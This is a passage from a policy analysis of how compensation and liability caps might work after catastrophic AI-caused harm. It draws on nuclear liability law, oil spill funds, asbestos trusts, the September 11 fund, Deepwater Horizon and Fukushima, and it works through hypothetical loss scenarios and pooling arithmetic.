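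Membership alone might not get anyone paid. An injured person in a country with weak courts may be unable to prove that a foreign model caused the harm, or to afford a lawyer where the developer is based. Tran suggests learning from the no-fault vaccine injury programs that international bodies set up during the COVID-19 pandemic. These paid people, including those in countries without reliable legal systems, without requiring them to show that the manufacturer was at fault. Under a similar program for AI, claimants would still have to show that AI caused the harm, which may be harder for a cyberattack than for a reaction shortly after an injection.

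Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it without permission. Nuclear law keeps a plant's operator liable even after a terrorist attack, on the theory that the operator is best placed to protect the site. A developer can test an open-weight model before release but can't guard every copy afterwards. Making the developer pay for all later harm might end open release, while exempting it would leave many victims with no one to seek compensation from.

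A treaty could require the original developer's state to contribute based on the computing power used in training, and let the joint tier pay even when nobody can identify a liable company. The second rule would depart from the nuclear treaties, which cover only damage for which an operator is liable. Many countries already have similar funds for people injured by uninsured or unknown drivers. Governments would have to accept that some of the money would compensate victims of crimes committed with models that none of their companies had built.

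### When pooling helps

Suppose the invented state and nine others of the same size agree to share all their losses equally. If event B, a $3 trillion disaster, hits one of them, each pays $300 billion, or 1% of GDP, instead of one state paying 10%. If the same faulty model causes a $3 trillion loss in each of the ten, each still owes $3 trillion, so the agreement doesn't reduce what any of them pays.

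Most disasters would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let σ be the standard deviation of each state's yearly losses, a measure of how much they vary, and ρ the correlation between any two states' losses. In a pool of n equal states, the standard deviation of each state's payment is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

The table gives the result as a percentage of what each state would face alone.

| Correlation between members' losses | 10 members | 100 members |
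|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.25, adding ninety members barely helps. The average cost per member is the same in every row because a pool changes who pays, not how much damage occurs. Nobody knows the correlation for AI, but it is probably higher than for reactors, because customers on every continent may rely on the same model, while radiation usually becomes less dangerous with distance.

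Event C is too large for any realistic pool to absorb easily, even if all the damage is in one country. Its $45 trillion of losses would be more than a third of the world's annual output. Spread over ten years, the cost would be nearly 4% of world output a year, more than ten times the share of national income that rich countries give in foreign aid. Few legislatures would vote to pay that much, even though the world economy could afford it.

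Small countries would gain most from pooling. A $300 billion loss could ruin a country whose GDP is $300 billion, but it would be 0.5% of the output of a group of states producing $60 trillion. The developer state would gain less. In the computing-power example, it supplies $56.5 billion of the $100 billion, so after a disaster at home it would receive $43.5 billion from abroad.

It might still join to protect its companies from foreign lawsuits, as Britain did for its nuclear suppliers. Other governments should be careful about giving up their citizens' right to sue in exchange for a fund as small as the nuclear ones, because victims could end up with less than they might have won in court.

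States can also help each other with goods and people. Tran cites the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries share resources and coordinate emergency relief. A similar agreement for AI disasters could cover spare transformers, medical teams and specialists who can rebuild damaged computer systems. That help would be most useful when some members had escaped the worst damage, but those members would need to keep enough equipment in case the same attack reached them next.

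## What victims receive when claims exceed the ceiling

Suppose a law limits total payments for one AI disaster to $100 billion. If event B causes $3 trillion of losses, victims recover an average of 3.3 cents per dollar claimed, even if everyone who promised money pays on time. If event C causes $45 trillion of losses, they recover about 0.2 cents. The usual way to divide the money is proration, in which every claimant receives the same fraction of their claim. Several countries have chosen other rules for nuclear accidents.

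### Dividing a fund that is too small

Suppose $500 billion of the claims after event B are for death and injury, and the other $2.5 trillion are for property and other losses. The table shows how much of each dollar claimed $100 billion would cover.

| Rule | Death and injury | Property and other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fractions | 3.3 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Death and injury first | 20 cents | Nothing |
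| Two-thirds set aside for death and injury, as in the Netherlands | 14.3 cents | 1.1 cents |
| First come, first served | 100 cents for the earliest claims, then nothing | 100 cents for the earliest claims, then nothing |

When claims exceed the ceiling, Finland and Sweden pay every victim the same fraction of their claim, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in National Legislation* (2026). Finland's financial regulator can set a provisional percentage while claims are still arriving. Paying equal fractions is easy to apply as a rule, but it gives a company that lost a warehouse the same fraction as a family that lost a parent, even though the company can probably bear the loss more easily.

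If a fund pays each valid claim in full until it runs out of money, claimants are paid first come, first served. After event B, it would pay one-thirtieth of the claims by value and nothing on the rest. Large companies and insurers would be among the first paid, because they have records and lawyers ready. Most people still in hospital would claim too late to be paid.

Romania and the United Arab Emirates pay claims for death and injury first, as the Revised Vienna Convention, a nuclear liability treaty, requires. France also puts these claims first, and would pay injured people under rules modelled on its workplace accident law before sharing out any remaining money. The drawback is that a family that escaped unhurt but whose house burned down would get nothing after event B.

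The Netherlands sets aside two-thirds of the operator's money for death and injury claims. Property owners share the other third with injured people whose claims are still partly unpaid. Slovenia uses the same split, but health and social insurers seeking reimbursement for treating the injured must claim from the property third. Otherwise, insurers' claims for hospital care could use up much of the money meant for the injured.

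Setting aside a share for death and injury claims does little good if the share is too small. Poland earmarks 10% of the operator's insurance for these claims. In the example, they make up a sixth of the total, so these claimants would receive more if everyone were paid the same fraction of their claim, unless they could also draw on the other 90%.

Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland leave much of the decision about how to divide the money until after an accident. Canada's cabinet could set priorities, limit payments for a type of damage or exclude it. This lets a government respond to the disaster that happened, but it invites every group of victims to lobby for a larger share.

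### Money for harm that appears later

Some harm takes years to appear, such as lasting illness from an engineered pathogen. If the fund holds back 20% of its $100 billion for late claims, the first payments after event B fall from 3.3 cents on the dollar to 2.7 cents. If no late claims arrive, the fund can pay the remaining $20 billion to the first claimants afterwards. If another $1 trillion of claims arrives, the late claimants share the $20 billion and get 2 cents on the dollar. The fund would have had to hold back 25% to pay everyone an equal 2.5 cents.

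The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes several ways to handle claims that exceed the ceiling. Slovakia, for example, divides its money by date, with 50% for claims made in the first six months, 30% for the next 18 months, and 20% for the rest of the first ten years. Unused money moves to the next period. Under a $100 billion ceiling, if claims of $2 trillion, $800 billion and $200 billion arrived in those periods, people would get 2.5 cents, 3.75 cents and 10 cents on the dollar, so a claimant would receive more by waiting, provided few others also waited.

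Spain does the opposite and pays claims made in the first three years before any made later. Someone who develops cancer in the fourth year would therefore be paid after the owner of a damaged building who claimed in the first year.

### The Price-Anderson procedure

The United States has no fixed order of priority for nuclear claims. The Price-Anderson Act provides a procedure instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), insurance and contributions from the owners of 95 reactors now provide up to $16.3 billion per accident. If claims may exceed that limit, the U.S. Code sets out the following steps:

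1. An insurer, the government or another interested party asks the federal court in the district of the accident to find that claims may exceed the limit.
2. Once the court makes that finding, total payments can't exceed 15% of the limit without its approval.
3. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission submits a plan for dividing the money among injuries, property damage and possible injuries that nobody has discovered yet. Others may submit their own plans, and the court can approve, change or reject any of them.
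4. Within 90 days of the court's finding, the president sends Congress an estimate of the losses above the limit, suggestions for raising money and one or more plans to compensate all valid claims in full.
5. Congress reviews the accident and takes "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide full and prompt compensation.

The 15% limit stops early claimants from emptying the fund. With a $100 billion AI ceiling, it would allow $15 billion of early payments, or half a cent for each dollar lost in event B. The court can approve larger payments if they are unlikely to interfere with a later plan. It can also stop victims from collecting on judgments they have won. Victims can accept emergency aid without giving up their claims, but the aid counts toward their final award.

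The money might also come slowly. Reactor owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the Congressional Research Service calculates that they would contribute at most about $2.3 billion a year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The commission can ask Congress to advance the money, to be repaid from the owners' later contributions.

Congress's part is the least certain. Senators can force a compensation plan out of committee after 20 days and limit floor debate to ten hours, but the House has no such procedure. Neither chamber has to vote for the plan, so CBO could score the undertaking at zero.

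Congress's response to claims above the ceiling is untested, because no American nuclear accident has produced claims above even the first layer of insurance. The largest payout, after Three Mile Island in 1979, was about $71 million in current dollars.

The ceiling depends heavily on what counts as one accident. At Fukushima, three reactors released radiation, and the damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion, because the industry would contribute separately for each reactor. Victims would receive about 53 cents on the dollar, compared with 18 cents if the three releases counted as one accident.

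### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

In 1973, two organizations and 40 people living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, then $560 million, in court. A federal judge ruled for them in 1977. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the court found that the cap violated due process by allowing property to be destroyed without compensation. It also found that the law denied equal protection by irrationally placing the cost of nuclear accidents on a few citizens.

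The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) and found neither violation, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) explains. Six justices joined the opinion. The other three agreed only with the result, because they thought the courts should not have heard the case.

Chief Justice Burger accepted that any ceiling would be somewhat arbitrary, but found $560 million permissible because experts thought a larger accident very unlikely and Congress had committed itself to act if one happened. He thought a guaranteed fund, together with that commitment, was a fair substitute for victims' ordinary right to sue a company that might soon run out of money. The law also made recovery easier by having reactor owners waive many of their usual defenses.

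Because the Court had these other reasons, an AI cap without any such promise might survive. But it would lose an important part of its legal defense, so lawyers for a capped industry would have good reason to want the promise in the statute. Congress strengthened the wording in 1988. The version the Court considered promised whatever action Congress thought necessary and appropriate to protect the public. The current version aims at "full and prompt compensation" and adds the president's plans.

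Burger also rejected the argument that a cap would make reactor owners careless. He pointed out that they needed a license and that an accident would damage their own plant. AI developers in the United States need no comparable license, and a model may cause harm without damaging its developer's buildings or computers, so a court would find this part of his reasoning harder to apply to them.

### Payments after oil spills

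Oil spills have tested proration. The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds are intergovernmental bodies that pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. When two large tankers sank off western Europe, the limit for one of these bodies, the 1992 Fund, was 135 million special drawing rights (SDR) per spill, including the shipowner's share.

The *Erika* sank off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometers of French coast. Compensation was limited to €184.8 million. Nobody knew how much hotels, restaurants and other tourism businesses would claim, so the fund at first paid only part of each loss its experts had assessed. The IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2002) gives the first three payment levels in the table, and the 2003 edition gives the last.

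| Date | Share of assessed loss paid | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | 50% | Tourism losses might reach €229 million |
| January 2001 | 60% | A new study put them at no more than about €183 million |
| June 2001 | 80% | Another study put them at no more than about €77 million |
| April 2003 | 100% | Most of the remaining uncertainty had gone |

In October 2001, a French government study concluded that the fund could safely pay claims in full. The fund's director thought late claims and generous court rulings could still push the total above the limit, so victims waited another 18 months for the last fifth of their money. By September 2009, payments had reached only €129.7 million, according to the IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2009), so with hindsight the fund could have paid in full from the start.

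It could do so only because the two largest claimants, the French government (€191 million) and the oil company Total (€143 million), had promised not to collect until everyone else had been paid in full. If their claims had ranked equally and courts had accepted them in full, everyone would have received about 40%. The French government also paid fishing and tourism businesses extra money while they waited. Total itself later paid the government's claim.

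Britain made a similar concession after the *Sea Empress* ran aground off Wales in 1996. The fund at first refused to pay anyone until it knew more about the total claims, so the ship's insurer agreed to help claimants in hardship (Hansard (1996)). In October 1997, the fund agreed to pay substantiated losses in full, after the government agreed that its own claim for clean-up costs would be paid last (Hansard (1997)).

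This concession would achieve much less after event B. If $500 billion of the $3 trillion were the state's own losses, standing aside would raise everyone else's payment from 3.3 cents to 4 cents on the dollar. The concession worked for the *Erika* because the other claims totaled less than the limit.

The *Prestige* spill of November 2002 was worse. It polluted the coasts of Spain and France, and total losses looked likely to reach €1 billion, against a limit of €171.5 million. The fund started paying 15% in May 2003. By 2005, its director expected the valid claims to total only €573 million, which would allow payments of 30%, but he wanted protection in case this estimate was wrong. The IOPC Funds (2016) describes what each government did:

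- France agreed to put its own claim last among French claimants.
- Spain provided a bank guarantee and promised to compensate everyone with a valid claim in Spain.
- Portugal declined to give a guarantee and accepted 15% of its assessed claim.

IOPC Funds (2022) reports that Spain's Supreme Court put the damage far higher in December 2018, and the final payment level fell to 15.22%. French claimants who settled still received 30%, because their government was last in line for payment, which covered the difference. Without the guarantees, the fund would have paid early claimants about twice their share and might have had to ask for the excess back 12 years later.

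### The Manville asbestos trust

Funds that start by paying claims in full can run out of money. When Manville, once the largest American producer of asbestos, emerged from bankruptcy in 1988, it set up a trust for people its products had made ill. The trust received about $2.2 billion and hoped to pay every claim in full. Its planners expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims over its lifetime, but more than 100,000 arrived within a year, according to *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* by Lederer (2005), who was the trust's chief financial officer.

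The Manville asbestos trust ran out of cash in July 1990, and a judge halted nearly all payments (Los Angeles Times' *Manville Trust for Asbestos Victims to Get Cash Infusion* (1990)). Manville promised the trust up to $520 million more, and a new plan was supposed to give priority to the most gravely ill. Most claimants then waited until 1995, when the trust resumed payments at 10% of each claim's value. Its chairman had said in 1994 that the trust hoped to raise the percentage once it knew more about future claims (Los Angeles Times (1994)), but it cut the percentage to 5% in 2001.

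A victim with a claim worth $200,000 could therefore receive $200,000, $20,000 or $10,000, depending largely on when they filed and settled it. The trust had meant to treat everyone equally, but because its forecasts were bad, victims who came earlier generally received more.

In 1983, an epidemiologist projected 45,000 claims by 2009 but warned that the number could exceed 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their X-rays also filed. By 2005, the trust had received about 690,000. Lederer reports that forecasts of cancer claims improved, but claims for milder conditions still depended heavily on court rulings, screening campaigns and the trust's own rules. Other asbestos trusts are still cutting payments. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023) reduced its payments from 8% to 7% in June 2023.

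An AI compensation fund would do better to copy the oil funds and start by paying a low percentage of each claim, because it could easily add to a payment later but would struggle to recover one from victims who had spent it. Low initial payments would hurt people who needed the money immediately, so the fund would also need emergency payments for hardship.

### Who bears the rest

After event B, a $100 billion ceiling leaves $2.9 trillion unpaid. If the law caps the developer's liability at the same amount, victims bear all of that loss unless they have their own insurance or the legislature votes more money, as Congress did after the September 11 attacks. But insurers might exclude AI disasters, just as American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them.

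If the law caps only the state's indemnity, victims can still claim the rest from the developer. Suppose the developer has $130 billion, about as much as Anthropic has on hand, and all of it goes to victims. The table shows what they receive for each dollar lost.

| What the law caps at $100 billion | Event A | Event B | Event C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's liability and the state's indemnity | 100 cents | 3.3 cents | 0.2 cents |
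| Only the state's indemnity | 100 cents | 7.7 cents | 0.5 cents |

Victims of event B get more than twice as much when the developer stays liable, but still lose most of what they are owed. In practice they would probably get less than 7.7 cents, because lenders and suppliers would also have claims on a bankrupt developer. Victims might recover something from companies that deployed the model or sold computing power to the developer, unless the law made the developer solely liable, as Trout proposes.

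The difference also affects a developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. If its own liability is capped and an indemnity pays the whole capped amount, the developer could cause event B and keep its $130 billion. If it stays liable for damages above the indemnity, its shareholders lose their entire investment.

### The case for a ceiling

The Congressional Research Service reports that the nuclear industry still considers liability limits essential for building new reactors. Critics call them a subsidy that protects companies from part of the cost of a severe accident. Supporters of a ceiling on AI liability could defend it on grounds of insurance, speed and certainty.

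Insurers need to know the most they could lose, and an ordinary policy limit sets that amount. A law can therefore require a developer to buy $10 billion of cover and still hold the developer liable for damage above that amount. Germany and Japan make reactor operators liable without limit but require them to hold only a fixed amount of insurance or other security. Unlimited liability might worry investors more than insurers, but investors can't lose more than they put in.

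Supporters also expect victims to get their money sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. This may well be true for smaller accidents, but mostly because one court handles the claims, companies waive defenses and money is available immediately. A law can provide all of this without a ceiling. Once claims approach the ceiling, it slows payment, because someone has to estimate total losses before paying any victim in full.

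Certainty is a better argument, because after event A victims could rely on a funded promise of $100 billion much more than on a lawsuit against a company that might go bankrupt. After event B, though, they could be certain of only 3.3 cents on the dollar. Capping the state's indemnity also keeps the promise within what the state can pay, but that is no reason to limit what the developer owes.

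## When governments pay beyond a legal cap

Under a $100 billion ceiling, victims of event B recover 3.3 cents on the dollar unless someone adds money later, as governments sometimes do. After the September 11 attacks and the Fukushima meltdowns, states provided far more than any law had promised. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, BP paid far more than its legal maximum. Other victims have waited decades for compensation or received only part of it.

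### The September 11 fund

Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress limited each airline's liability to the insurance it already had. The same law set up a federal fund for the injured and the relatives of the dead, with no limit on total payments. It made these payments an obligation of the government, so the special master who ran the fund could make awards without another vote in Congress. Claimants gave up the right to sue over the attacks, with narrow exceptions, so the fund protected the airlines as well as the victims.

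The special master of the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had 120 days to decide a claim and another 20 to authorize payment, and could not consider whether anyone had been negligent. By June 2004, the fund had paid or authorized 2,425 death claims, averaging just over $2 million each, and had about 400 left to process, Insurance Journal reported. The original fund awarded $7.049 billion to 5,560 claimants (Szymendera, 2024, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*).

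Congress was more cautious when it reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2011 for people who had become ill after working at the crash sites or living nearby. It capped spending at $2.775 billion, then raised the cap to $7.375 billion in 2015. By February 2019, the fund had awarded nearly $5 billion and had almost 20,000 claims and amendments pending. Officials estimated they needed another $5 billion, according to NY1's *9/11 fund running out of money for those with illnesses* (2019). The special master announced that the fund would pay pending claims filed by 1 February at 50% of their previous value and later claims at 30%.

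The cuts took effect on 25 February and lasted five months. 911 Health Watch condemned them on the day of the announcement in *911 Health Statement on Cuts to Compensation For Those Injured by 9/11* (2019), and members of Congress promised to renew the fund. That July, Congress passed a law that removed the limit and funds all awards through fiscal 2092. By early September, the fund had restored the $193.7 million it had cut, according to *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya* (Bhattacharyya, 2019). Nearly 1,700 people had received reduced awards, so the average cut was about $114,000.

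The reopened September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had awarded $18.56 billion by the end of August 2026, according to its *VCF Program Statistics* (2026). That is two and a half times the limit Congress removed, and people can still claim until October 2090. The fund receives around 900 new claims a month, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Payment is slower than it was for the families in 2004. In August 2026, the fund was deciding claims from before May 2025, so even people with complete paperwork were waiting about 16 months.

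### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. The law made BP responsible for the whole cleanup but limited its liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, to $75 million. A trust fund financed by a tax on oil could cover costs above that cap, up to $1 billion per spill.

BP paid much more than the $75 million cap. Under pressure from the Obama administration, it agreed in June 2010 to finance a $20 billion claims facility. In October it told a court that it was waiving the cap, according to Claims Journal (2010). By 10 February 2011, less than ten months after the explosion, the facility had paid $3.4 billion, or 45 times the cap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*. The facility had paid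 something on only 38% of claims, and many people complained of delays. BP expected the spill to cost it about $41 billion, including cleanup and penalties. It was still paying in 2025, when it put $1.2 billion toward its Gulf settlement, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

The waiver cost BP less than these figures suggest, because a court might not have applied the cap. The cap did not apply if BP had been grossly negligent or if a breach of federal safety rules had caused the spill. The House also voted in July 2010 to abolish the cap, but the Senate did not vote on a similar bill. Transocean, which owned the rig, sought a different limit, claiming that under an 1851 law it owed only $26.7 million, the value of the sunken rig, according to PBS (2010).

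Political pressure worked on BP because BP could afford to pay. The law never required an offshore operator to show that it could cover more than $150 million, so a smaller company could have met every requirement and still gone bankrupt. The trust fund would not have helped victims much. By November 2010 it had spent or committed more than $690 million on the spill, which left about $310 million under the $1 billion limit. BP had repaid the government more than $600 million by then, but the repayments did not increase the amount the fund could still spend on the spill. If BP had refused to pay or run out of money, Congress would have had to choose between approving more money and leaving most of the losses with the victims.

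### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima reactors, had unlimited liability but only a fixed amount of cover. After the 2011 meltdowns, it owed far more than it could pay. It received ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract with the government. The state has since kept the company solvent through a public corporation that gives it grants as compensation payments come due.

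These grants had reached ¥11.55 trillion by 23 July 2026, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). That is 61 times the indemnity payment. The two together total about ¥11.7 trillion, or more than $70 billion. TEPCO and other nuclear companies are supposed to repay the grants through contributions over several decades, so electricity customers may bear much of the cost. But the state had to provide the money up front, and it bears the risk that TEPCO never earns enough to repay its share.

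TEPCO made provisional payments to Fukushima victims, so they did not have to wait for one final settlement. Its July 2026 request for funds was its 171st. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) puts total payments at ¥11.55 trillion by April 2025, including decontamination and other costs. About ¥4 trillion of that was permanent compensation for individuals, including people who evacuated voluntarily, and ¥7.4 trillion was for companies and sole proprietors.

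The Japanese state faced costs even though TEPCO's liability was unlimited. TEPCO could pay only what its assets allowed, and its bankruptcy would have left the government to compensate the victims and deal with a failed electricity company. A government could face the same choice between supporting an AI developer and letting it fail if hospitals and banks depended on the developer's models. But TEPCO's customers still needed electricity after the accident, which gave the company income to repay the state. An AI developer's customers might switch to a competitor or stop using the technology.

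### Late and partial payments

The United States conducted nearly 200 nuclear weapons tests above ground between 1945 and 1962, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. Congress did not create a program to compensate uranium workers and people exposed to the fallout until 1990. Bippus reported that the program had paid $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 people from 1992 until it expired in June 2024. The average payment was about $63,000, compared with $2 million for a death claim from the original September 11 fund.

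The program covered people exposed to fallout from the tests only if they had lived in 22 largely rural counties in Arizona, Nevada and Utah. Fallout had spread well beyond those counties, as the Arms Control Association's *Congress Lets Aid Program for Downwinders Expire* points out. After 2000, Congress often considered covering more places but did not do so for 25 years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* notes that a National Research Council study ordered by Congress did not support a larger area, which gave opponents some evidence for their position.

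Maggie Billiman, whose father died of a cancer she attributes to fallout, asked in 2024, "Why do we have to beg to pass RECA?" Congress revived the compensation program about 13 months after it expired and made more people eligible. Under Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), people can qualify if they spent at least a year in an affected area between January 1951 and November 1962. People who lived near waste from the wartime atomic bomb project are also newly eligible and have filed more than 23,000 claims, according to Legis1. The program will end again in December 2027 unless Congress extends it.

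Another federal fund, for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, has paid claimants only part of what they are due. Congress set it up in 2015 to pay every claimant the same percentage of the amount due as money became available. It has now paid more than $10 billion, according to The Dallas Express' *Justice Department announces $2.8 billion payout to terrorism victims*. But claimants whose cases are unrelated to September 11 have received only 24% of what they are due, according to *Compensation for 9/11 Victims and Their Families*, a paper by the law firm Akin Gump. Congress has extended the fund from 2026 to 2039, as Edgeworth Economics' *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks* explains. The extension gives claimants more time to collect but does not guarantee them more money.

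### A biased sample

Disasters after which someone created a large fund are easy to find because the fund publishes statistics, while those after which the government paid nothing leave far fewer records. A list of well-known cases therefore exaggerates how often governments pay beyond a cap, and adding cases of late or partial payment only partly corrects this. The radiation program, for example, is well documented because Congress eventually paid. By contrast, Congress never added money to the Manville asbestos trust after it ran short.

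Caps that no accident has reached, including the one in the Price-Anderson Act, provide no evidence about whether governments would pay beyond them. The remaining cases are too few to support an estimate of the chance of a rescue after an AI disaster, but they suggest some conditions that make a rescue more likely.

### Conditions that favor a rescue

A government can more easily pay beyond a legal cap when the bill is small relative to its budget. The September 11 fund was short $5 billion in 2019, about half a percent of that year's federal deficit, and Congress could cover the shortfall without raising taxes. If a disaster killed a million people, awards at the original fund's average would cost $2 trillion. Congress created no comparable fund for the families of Americans who died of COVID-19. It spent trillions of dollars on relief, but most households received standard payments that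 did not depend on their losses.

Victims also do better when they are organized and the public can see what happened to them. About half of the claims to the reopened September 11 fund have come from responders, many of whom belonged to police and fire departments with strong unions. The 2019 law is named after three responders. Families in thinly populated counties, including Navajo families, probably had less influence, and their losses were easier to overlook because their illnesses appeared slowly.

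When a company is clearly at fault and has money, politicians can press it to pay victims instead of using public funds. The White House could press BP to compensate Gulf businesses, so Congress did not have to raise taxes or borrow. TEPCO was just as easy to identify but could not pay, so the Japanese state had to supply the money.

Victims can get help more easily when causation is clear, but a government can replace proof with a simple rule. Claimants to the September 11 fund usually need to show that they were at an eligible site and have an illness on an official list. Szymendera explains that in 2012 officials added more than 60 types of cancer to the list because they were associated with the exposures, without estimating the chance that a given exposure would cause cancer. The county boundaries in the radiation program served a similar purpose. Such rules spare victims from proving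 what caused a particular tumor, but they can exclude people who were exposed a few miles away.

### Which conditions an AI catastrophe would meet

Event A, at $100 billion, would be the best candidate for a rescue. The loss is less than 2% of the hypothetical state's annual revenue, and a developer with $130 billion might be able to pay it. But an AI developer might lose most of its revenue after the event, whereas BP still had oil to sell after its spill.

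The kind of harm, as well as its size, would affect whether a government paid beyond the cap. If an AI-enabled attack cut off one region's power for months, the victims would live near one another, share representatives in the legislature and easily prove that they were there. If a faulty model caused modest losses at thousands of companies in dozens of countries, each company might have to prove that the model, not its own software or staff, was to blame. If criminals used an altered open-weight model, politicians would have no obvious company to pressure.

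Event B would have many visible victims, but the cost would far exceed what the developer could pay and would equal half of the state's annual revenue. The $2.8 trillion above a $200 billion ceiling is about 150 times the total the reopened September 11 fund has awarded in 15 years. The legislature would probably vote for some relief, but past rescues are weak evidence that it would pay anything close to the full amount.

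Almost everyone would be a victim of event C, so political demand for help would be extremely strong, but the state could not pay in full.

### What a likely rescue adds to the cost

A budget score for a capped indemnity leaves out money that a later legislature may vote to pay. For each event with a loss L above the ceiling C, let p be its yearly probability, q the chance that the legislature pays more, and f the share of the remaining loss it would then cover. The state's real expected cost is:

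Scored cost + the sum of p × q × f × (L − C)

Suppose the invented state has a legal cap of $200 billion. After event B, the legislature has a 60% chance of covering half of the remaining $2.8 trillion. After event C, it has a 50% chance of approving another $5 trillion. The table shows the expected cost per year.

| | Event A | Event B | Event C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored cost | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion | $1.22 billion |
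| Later votes | $0 | $0.84 billion | $0.25 billion | $1.09 billion |
| Real expected cost | $1 billion | $1.04 billion | $0.27 billion | $2.31 billion |

The chances of a rescue in this example are hypothetical, but any realistic chance makes the score too low. Here the expected cost is almost double the score. If developers paid a premium based on the score, they would pay nothing for the chance of a later vote to exceed the cap, even though that chance might make customers and investors more willing to rely on the developers.

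A lower ceiling also saves less than it appears to. Cutting it to $100 billion reduces the scored cost by $110 million a year, but the expected saving is only $80 million a year if the legislature still covers, on average, 30% of the uncompensated loss from event B.

Victims can't rely on the extra money, even if it is likely. In this example, victims of event B are certain of only 6.7 cents on the dollar. They have a 60% chance of receiving 53 cents in total and a 40% chance of receiving only the 6.7 cents, for an average of about 35 cents. A family can't count on receiving that average when it needs to pay for surgery, and a bank would be unwise to lend against money the legislature hasn't approved. People who need money in the first month may lose their homes even if the legislature approves more a year later.

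An insurer that paid victims early in the hope of a government rescue could not spread the risk across its customers as it can with house fires. A single vote would decide all their claims, so the insurer would recover money on all of them or none.
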